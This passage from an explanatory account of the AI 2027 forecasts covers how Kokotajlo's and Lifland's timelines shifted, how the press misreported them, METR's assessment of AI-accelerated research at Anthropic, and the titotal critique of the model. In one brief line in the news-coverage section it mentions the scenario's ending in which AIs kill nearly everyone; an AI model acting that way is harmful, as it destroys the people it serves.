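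Kokotajlo also gave some weight to a much cruder method, extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off, as the project acknowledged, so this is weak support for a date in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo also had some private information that pointed towards earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast within a few months and expected to move it earlier.

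### How the AGI medians changed

News reports were mostly about AGI or superintelligence, not coding. For AGI, the two forecasters use a milestone called Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means an AI that could automate 95% of America's remote jobs after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.

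In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's all-things-considered medians, in a table that starts with their views at the beginning of 2025.

| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed |
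| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | No change since 2022 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and perhaps intuitions shaped by slower gains from pretraining |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | No change |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | The April model's medians of 2027 and 2028 for SC, with extra time for the model's possible faults and for other methods that gave later dates |
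| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | Mostly the new model, against his own intuition |
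| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

("Downlift" presumably refers to a METR trial from that month, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.)

The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved three and a half. Most of Kokotajlo's change came before the new model was public. Lifland moved his median by two years in July for two reasons, corrections to the old model and downlift. Criticism of the model therefore probably affected his final judgment, although he didn't say how much of the change came from each.

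Part of Lifland's shift concerns what happens after AIs can code. In April he put AGI one year after SC, and in January he put it two and a half years after AC. The gap is longer partly because AC should come before SC, but the new model also has slower progress after coding is automated. Lifland thought this progress was too slow because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. He therefore set his AGI median a year and a half earlier than the model's, even though his AC median was a year and a half later than the model's.

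### The news reports

The scenario's title and its violent ending made the revision easy to dramatise. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) ran under a subheading about a "doomer scenario" moving to 2030. A repost of an article from the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens with the false claim that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and only in one of its two endings. The article then gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence.

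The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It correctly described 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" with his warning about uncertainty. It also reported a delay of about three years, the project's own figure at the time. But it said the superintelligence forecast had moved from 2027 to 2034 without explaining why the two delays differed so much.

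eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the forecasters as "backpedaling". It noted that Kokotajlo had never treated 2027 as a certainty, but wrongly called that year his central estimate. In the post that eWeek quoted, he had said that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

Both The Independent and eWeek used that post to explain the December revision. In it, Kokotajlo says that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He wrote this in November, before the new model came out, according to the AI Futures Project's history. The remark suggests that AI progress had disappointed the forecasters, but disappointing measurements account for only 0.6 of the five years by which the model's dates moved. eWeek also included a comment from Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, about the inertia of institutions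 and infrastructure, which may be a good reason to doubt the scenario but isn't why the model's dates moved.

Both outlets also noted that the update gave no date for AI destroying humanity, and eWeek contrasted this with the original scenario. The April timelines model had no such date either. The extinction was part of the scenario, and the team had not published a new scenario.

### The project's clarification

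The AI Futures Project replied in January with a post that named articles in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and criticized The Washington Post. The group attributed the errors in the coverage to three confusions.

The project wrote that The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had mistakenly treated 2027 as a confident prediction. It said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 and had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario. The complaint is fair, but the project should have expected people to remember the year in its title better than the caveats.

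The old figure of 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. All of the named outlets except Inc. compared it with the date the new model gives when its parameters are set to their medians, and The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. The forecasters' medians were later than their modes, so a journalist who quoted the mode in April and the median in January would have reported a delay even if no number had changed.

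The project called the comparison wrong "but tricky", and admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. A journalist who wanted to compare two medians or two modes would have had to search for one of the numbers. The post included a table that listed modes, medians and median-parameter dates side by side for each forecast.

A median-parameter date, such as 2034 for superintelligence, isn't a reliable estimate of the model's median either. Lifland's all-things-considered median for TED-AI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's median of around mid-2036. TED-AI is a lower milestone than superintelligence, so the 2034 date was well before the full simulation's median for superintelligence.

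**Attributing Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo.** The model's website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's median inputs. A note in the top left corner identified the inputs as his, but four of the outlets, again all except Inc., implied that the forecast was Kokotajlo's. The project changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs. Readers who know only the scenario's best-known author are now less likely to make this mistake, but they may overlook that Lifland expects AGI about four years later.

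Readers other than journalists also struggled, and the project said their feedback was another reason it wrote the clarification. Under the December announcement, one commenter had praised the team for moving its AC median from 2027 to 2031. The AI Futures Project replied, evidently through Kokotajlo, that for him the shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029". The 2027 starting point matches the output of the old time-horizon method, but Kokotajlo's own median for SC in April 2025 had been 2028.

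## The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo had expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months, and he did. On 2 April 2026, he moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half.

New time-horizon data were the main reason for the revisions. METR's revised measurements showed a steeper recent trend. Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the fast growth that had begun in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo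 also lowered the horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The doubling time probably mattered more than the threshold. If the horizon starts at GPT-5's 26 minutes and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last (Lifland's median), lowering the threshold from three years to one moves the forecast about three months earlier. Shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 moves it about 13 months earlier.

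METR's measurements had also become much noisier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributed the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and a test that the best models had nearly saturated. The interval covers more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over a year of progress, nearly as much as Kokotajlo's whole revision. A trend through many models is more certain than any single measurement, but the forecasters had changed their minds because of the newest measurements.

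Other measures also suggested that progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data that the researchers had held back, a stricter test than fitting curves to past data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. This makes the faster pace more credible, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, since reasoning models could have been a one-time gain.

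The forecasters gave some weight to two less direct signs. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the forecasters expected, though many others expected it later.

### Grading the scenario

The forecasters had meanwhile found another way to estimate the date, by measuring how fast real events were progressing relative to their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each quantity the scenario had predicted with what had happened. A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

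In February, the forecasters estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, though the figure depended on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July they had more data and preferred 75%. In August they gave a range of 70–90%, but part of the rise may have come from dropping some expired predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

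The AI Futures Project calculated that the automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates seem to assume that AC arrives in the scenario around the end of 2026, a few months before the superhuman coder (SC). Applying the 75% pace to the scenario's March 2027 date for SC gives about November 2027.

The scenario's grades were worst for public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the forecasters had chosen, and for the research speedup. The forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so the speedup had started from a lower level than they had thought. Among the qualitative predictions, the early-2026 chapter on coding automation held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter was wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects.

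This method has an obvious weakness, because assuming a steady 75% of the story's pace also assumes that the story's 2027 explosion in progress will come. The grades cover only the slower part of the story, before the most disputed predictions fall due. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay the later stages unless AI's help made up for it.

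### Coding uplift and revenue

On 16 August the project changed how it decides what an AC requires. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* named two "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. Both complaints dated from the dispute over the April 2025 model. The project kept the time-horizon method and added two others, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue.

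A coding uplift of 1 means that programmers work no faster with AI than without it, so the forecasters extrapolate the part above 1, as Lifland had meant to do with the research speedup in the April 2025 program. If today's uplift is u, the uplift at AC is U, and the part above 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2x today, 20x at AC and a doubling time of five months. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

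| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x at AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x today | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x today | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x today | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement for AC now has little effect on the forecast, which is an improvement over using time horizons. The uncertainty is now mostly about how much AI helps programmers today. Forecasters who disagree only about this can reach dates two and a half years apart.

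All the values in the table come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in an April survey, with a geometric mean of 4x. Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour as a whole was 1.7x, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher. Kokotajlo weighed these figures by judgment rather than by formula and settled on 2x.

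The doubling time is based mainly on Anthropic's surveys of its staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If it had arrived on trend, the seven months would have been about a year, and the doubling time would have been three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

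He argued that employees' exaggeration distorts the growth rate less than the level. If staff always triple the part of their speedup multiplier above 1, the tripling cancels out of the growth rate. But the two surveys differed, since the first figure is a median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and people's known difficulty in judging their own speed.

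Code output is another check on productivity estimates. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under every standard economic model he tried, this increase implies researchers became more than twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

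The full model uses uplift less directly. The forecasters now enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the capability that AC requires, which they previously set from time horizons. The model also accounts for AI's help with research, so its dates can be earlier than those from the simple formula.

For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC and calculated when the trend would reach that amount. They expected growth to slow from tenfold a year to fivefold to sevenfold, so the next tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

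Whether revenue growth slows depends heavily on Anthropic. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share did. One commenter on the project's blog trusted revenue the least of the three methods, because enterprise trials and supplier-financed deals can keep it rising even if the AIs don't improve. Another noted that competition can hold revenue down however capable the AIs become. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of what level of uplift would count as AC.

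Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date, and he became slightly more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. But he chose them all with the same general sense of how close AC was, and each method extends recent progress by the same few companies. The agreement is some evidence that no single method has gone badly wrong, but much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

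The August all-things-considered forecasts for AC were:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He put the chance of AC by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

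### Errors the forecasters reported themselves

The August update also corrected several problems, apparently without prompting from critics. For example, the earlier version had applied every software improvement immediately, although a company must train a new model before it benefits from most of them. Adding the training time made very fast progress after AC less likely.

A second problem made AC arrive too early. The program calculated how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs as if humans were doing research without AI, but by 2026 AI was noticeably speeding research up. Suppose effective compute is growing 10% faster than the rate used in the program, measured in tenfold increases per year. Each observed doubling then takes 10% more effective compute, on the same scale, than the program calculates, so the program underestimates how much AC will need. The program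 also includes AI's speedup when it simulates the future, which brings the date forward again.

The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

The forecasters had also never settled whether their dates allowed for events such as government intervention. Their published explanations implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that no such events would occur. From August on, all their forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

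This makes the new medians look earlier than forecasts that allow for a slowdown. If a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall chance falls to 40% and the overall median is later. Kokotajlo's November 2027 therefore isn't directly comparable with the 2028 he gave in April 2025. The 2028 forecast was for SC, a harder milestone, and was supposed to allow for outside events. Nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the new condition, because the forecasters hadn't agreed on the old one.

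The condition may also fail. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. If companies did slow down, a late AC would no longer show that the forecasts were wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, the forecasters made a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with an SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best and give up AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also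 gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Since an SAR must be able to code, the new forecast implies that Lifland's median for AC moved at least two years earlier.

The biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since.

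METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

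Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up research progress by a factor of 1.7. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives this figure. Using METR's figure for all companies instead gives only 1.3. They calculated that a 1.7x speedup put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the research speedup had been among the measures furthest behind it.

A speedup of 1.7x in overall progress requires a much larger speedup in labour, because experiments also need computing power. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November 2026.

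The team then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
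| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the least convincing. It discards nearly all of the model's runs and relies on the few that happened to match. If a measurement is that far from a model's predictions, the model's structure may be wrong, in which case the matching runs are no more reliable than the others. Also requiring the runs to show a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 gave later dates. The team looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They had published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main result.

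### How much of the acceleration was AI?

Outsiders could not fully check METR's judgment because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it might not apply to messier work.

Anthropic's statements were fairly close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That figure relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

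The most detailed objections came from Tadepalli (2026), a blogger who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive. If this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Greenblatt.

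Tadepalli also doubted the estimates of Anthropic's employees, who had reported in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast with AI. If speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the AI Futures Model, even a sevenfold speedup is equivalent to having 49 times the staff. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AIs, which is an odd implication. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speedup of only 1.3x.

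The OpenAI figure is useful but probably too low, because it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, and Tadepalli expected the true number to be somewhat higher. If the true number is anywhere near 1.3x, though, AI's help with labour would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, and the 1.7x behind the November forecasts would be far too high.

Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a large effect, at least outside Anthropic. In October the company reported no significant speedup in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its new Gemini models had still caught up with its rivals' public models. Tadepalli thought this would have been unlikely if better internal AIs decided the race. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

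Tadepalli's other main objection was that METR's findings support the SAR forecast much better than the 35–65% for TED-AI. METR had studied progress in automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that this automation is coming, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for real-world data. METR's findings don't help settle that disagreement.

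The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position in between in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

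## How the errors were found, admitted and corrected

In 2025, outsiders found most of the mistakes in the forecasters' timelines model, and the forecasters took half a year to respond in full. By August 2026, they were listing their own mistakes when they announced revisions.

### The exchange with titotal

titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. But the story kept spreading. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about it drew millions of views, so titotal started reading the code.

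Much of the argument took place in private. For several weeks titotal sent questions to members of the team, then showed a draft of the critique to Lifland, who checked it for factual errors. Lifland disagreed with it on method and philosophy, but he accepted some of the criticisms and promised to change the forecast's write-up.

titotal posted the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, at 13:35 on 19 June 2025. Lifland's reply, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, appeared at 18:22. He conceded some mistakes, put the communication problems down to "lack of polish rather than malice", and promised titotal $500.

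Both sides stayed polite while discussing the work bluntly. titotal called the model "pretty bad" but described the team as helpful and kind. Lifland wrote that the model was "(unfortunately)" the best in the world and challenged others to do better.

Lifland also wrote that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later added a marked edit saying that changes prompted by the critique might plausibly do so. In July he moved his own AGI median to a date two years later, partly because of corrections to the model.

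The AI Futures Project published its full response in December 2025 and apologized for the delay. It opened by disagreeing with most of the criticism and denying that the problems made the model bad. Near the end, however, it answered each of twelve smaller criticisms and accepted more than half of them at least in part. It considered superexponential growth the most important disagreement, and on that issue it had moved further from titotal's position.

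In June, titotal thanked the team for engaging in good faith but put off answering most of Lifland's points until he explained the updated model. titotal doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point answer to the December response either. The closest thing is the January 2026 comment, in which titotal asked for more validation against data. That was also one of the main complaints in June, so the lack of a full answer shouldn't be read as agreement.

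### Could outsiders find the errors?

Critics could find the errors mostly because the code was public. The write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal had to get the speedup formula from the program. Johnson needed to change only one input to show how little the starting horizon mattered. A writer on AI governance had also tried the code, found the superexponential curve suspicious, and set its probability to roughly zero.

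Outsiders couldn't check everything. titotal couldn't find the website's time-horizon graph in the public code, so outsiders could see that the curve looked odd but couldn't find the plotting error, which the team discovered months later. The all-things-considered forecasts came with no calculation, so titotal left them out of the critique. titotal also noticed that the program seemed to start each simulation on the day someone ran it. If so, the same inputs could give a different answer a month later, making published results harder to reproduce.

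Review before publication had caught none of the main problems. Hundreds of people had commented on the scenario, and the team had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received a later draft. But a team member said afterwards that almost none of those recipients seemed to have looked at it, and that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. FutureSearch's forecasters did look at it, but the team mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs.

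Publishing the code helped get the model's errors found and corrected, but only because the scenario's fame prompted someone to spend their spare time writing a critique almost as long as the forecast. An equally faulty model without a famous story might still be uncorrected.

### How quickly did the team admit them?

Lifland was quick to admit problems of presentation and argument. On the day of the critique he accepted that the published graph didn't represent the model well, withdrew the argument about release delays, and conceded that the RE-Bench step was probably unnecessary. (He had seen the draft, so he'd had more than five hours to think about it.)

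The speedup bug took about six months to find, although no other coding error had as large a measured effect on the forecast dates. In June, Lifland wrote that the overall effect of AI's help seemed intuitively reasonable to him, but this was a poor check for the bug because it left the starting and final speedups unchanged.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong had even suggested the repair, which was to split progress into a human part and an AI part and let only the AI part grow exponentially. This is essentially what Lifland had meant to program. If anyone on the team had followed up on the suggestion, they would probably have found the bug.

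It was reasonable for Lifland to spend less time on a model he had already replaced, but the replacement contained the same formula.

titotal corrected mistakes quickly too. Besides withdrawing the accusation of a falsehood about the RE-Bench dates, titotal added a note that runs with median inputs only approximate the full simulation. Another edit concedes that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks might not be a superintelligence, since some existing software already took a thousand person-years to write. At least one small slip survived. titotal wrote that some of the scenario's reviewers "only saw bits of it", which seems to refer to the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus had received the whole draft and read a little of it, as a commenter pointed out two days later.

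### Did the team measure the effects and mark the edits?

The team measured the effects well. It reran both the old model and the May version with only the speedup bug fixed, and published both comparisons. In May, Lifland had already separated the effects of the individual changes. Without this work, nobody could tell the bug's nine-month effect from the 27-month effect of all the changes together.

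Both figures come from the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project gave no comparable figure for the benchmarks-and-gaps method, although Lifland had trusted that method more. In that method, AI's help with research moved his median about four years earlier, so a faulty speedup formula could have mattered at least as much as in the time-horizon method.

The record of edits is less complete. The project marked its significant changes to the write-up after the critique, and the April text is available in archived copies. The revised website graph shows the original curve alongside real runs of the model. But the project published the May update without announcing it, and later changed its summary of the December model's delay from three years to three to five years without explaining why.

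The AI Futures Project has since improved its practice. In April 2026 it said it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and reminded readers that it had promised to move them in either direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* opens by briefly stating how little the dates had changed, and explains that it was late because of work on other publications.

### Did the corrections reach people who knew only the headline?

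As far as anyone can tell, the corrections did not reach most of the scenario's readers. They appeared in a research supplement, a comment thread and a long blog post, none of which had an audience like the scenario's. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the model hadn't generated the story. When newspapers misreported the new forecasts in January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected the reports on its own blog, where few of the newspapers' readers would have seen the correction.

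The team could have served readers better in June by adding a disclaimer about how Lifland had chosen the model's inputs. Lifland said then that he hesitated to add one because people outside his intellectual community might conclude that the model was useless, when he thought it was informative. His concern was reasonable, since people do tend to treat any admitted guess as worthless. But without the disclaimer, readers could wrongly assume that the dates followed from the data. The forecast got a disclaimer in December.

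There are a few signs that news of the errors spread. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the critique on his blog. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later mentioned a graph circulating online with a curve labelled "Original (Erroneous)".

Some readers didn't care whether the model was right, so a correction would matter little to them. A newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the model's rigour really mattered, since almost any alarm about AI that went viral was welcome.

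### Should anyone publish or use a model this weak?

titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. The complaint was that the team had presented a "shoddy toy model" as rigorous research, attached it to a gripping story and promoted the two together, and that people were making life decisions because of it. Physicists, titotal wrote, generally want a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it. titotal declined to offer another forecast, which would also be shaky and would encourage false confidence. The advice was instead to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty, and to avoid anything that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

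The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, which it called "vibes", and that combining a model with intuition is better. It compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects them to predict how a war would go.

Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, and one who avoids expensive commitments because the future is uncertain is assuming that it may be close. Lifland would rather guess a probability, say a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, and see whether law school still looks worthwhile.

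This is a good argument for having some estimate, but it doesn't show that the April model improves on the estimate one already has. Intuition had supplied most of the model's influential inputs, so combining the model with intuition partly counts the same opinion twice. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that experts who draw curves to fit their hunches provide a different kind of evidence from experts who extend a measured trend. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the inputs towards his existing beliefs to some extent, though he had tried not to. But building the model had changed both his and Kokotajlo's medians before publication, so it must have done more than reproduce their existing views.

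The case for publishing the model is stronger than the case for relying on its result. The project wanted readers to see where its dates came from, and others to be able to build on the work or criticise it. The critique supports publishing, because titotal could not have found a coding error if the forecast had been a private hunch. But the team could have published the same code without putting a simplified graph on the scenario's website. The project correctly said that the scenario had gone viral and the model had not, but titotal's complaint was that the model had lent the scenario credibility with people who never examined the model.

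Ben West, a commenter under the critique, was confused by titotal's advice not to base decisions on the model. He would have understood if titotal had concluded only that 2027 was somewhat less likely than the authors thought, but he wanted to know which less shoddy model people should use instead.

Gregory Lewis answered that the critique instead supported the conclusion that the forecast shouldn't persuade anyone who wasn't already persuaded. He suggested that people who must use models use many, including some in which progress slows down or stops, and give AI 2027's model very little weight. Suppose someone gives it a weight of 10%, and the other models together put the chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 at 10%. The time-horizon method put that chance at 55% before the corrections and 30% afterwards, so the combined estimate falls from 14.5% to 12%. That is a drop of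 2.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for someone who relied on the method alone.

In a comment, the forecaster Peter Wildeford described a less elaborate forecast he had recently made from METR's paper, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance of 2027. He thought fewer of titotal's objections applied to it, though it still allowed too little uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

JWS, who had read a draft of the critique, denied that a bad model is always better than none. JWS's examples included the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which people had used to justify austerity in Europe. The paper became much less convincing after other researchers found that a spreadsheet error had left about five of some twenty countries out of an average.

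West replied that by "model" he meant any basis for a decision, including intuition, which he thought deserved no special trust. That settles part of the disagreement, because JWS meant only formal, quantified models. The Reinhart–Rogoff case still shows how people can use a precise number to win arguments that the evidence behind it doesn't support. But the case is a better argument against relying on a new result than against publishing one, since others have to see a study before they can correct it.

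Lifland said he basically agreed with titotal's advice to prepare for uncertainty. He mostly didn't want people to do things that would backfire badly if AGI took a long time. But he found the advice hard to follow without some idea of the probabilities. If extreme uncertainty means AGI is equally likely in each of the next thousand years, the chance within five years is 0.5%, and most people can ignore it. If it means giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is much higher. He wanted to know what probability titotal gave to AGI by 2030.

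The governance writer who had tried the code doubted that robust plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current government immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be a poor choice in both cases. This is probably the best objection to titotal's advice. It also makes titotal's other complaint more serious, because people depend more on the forecast being right when no compromise works. The governance writer also looked for people who had changed their lives because of AI 2027 and found fairly moderate hedges, such as saving less for a few years or postponing children.

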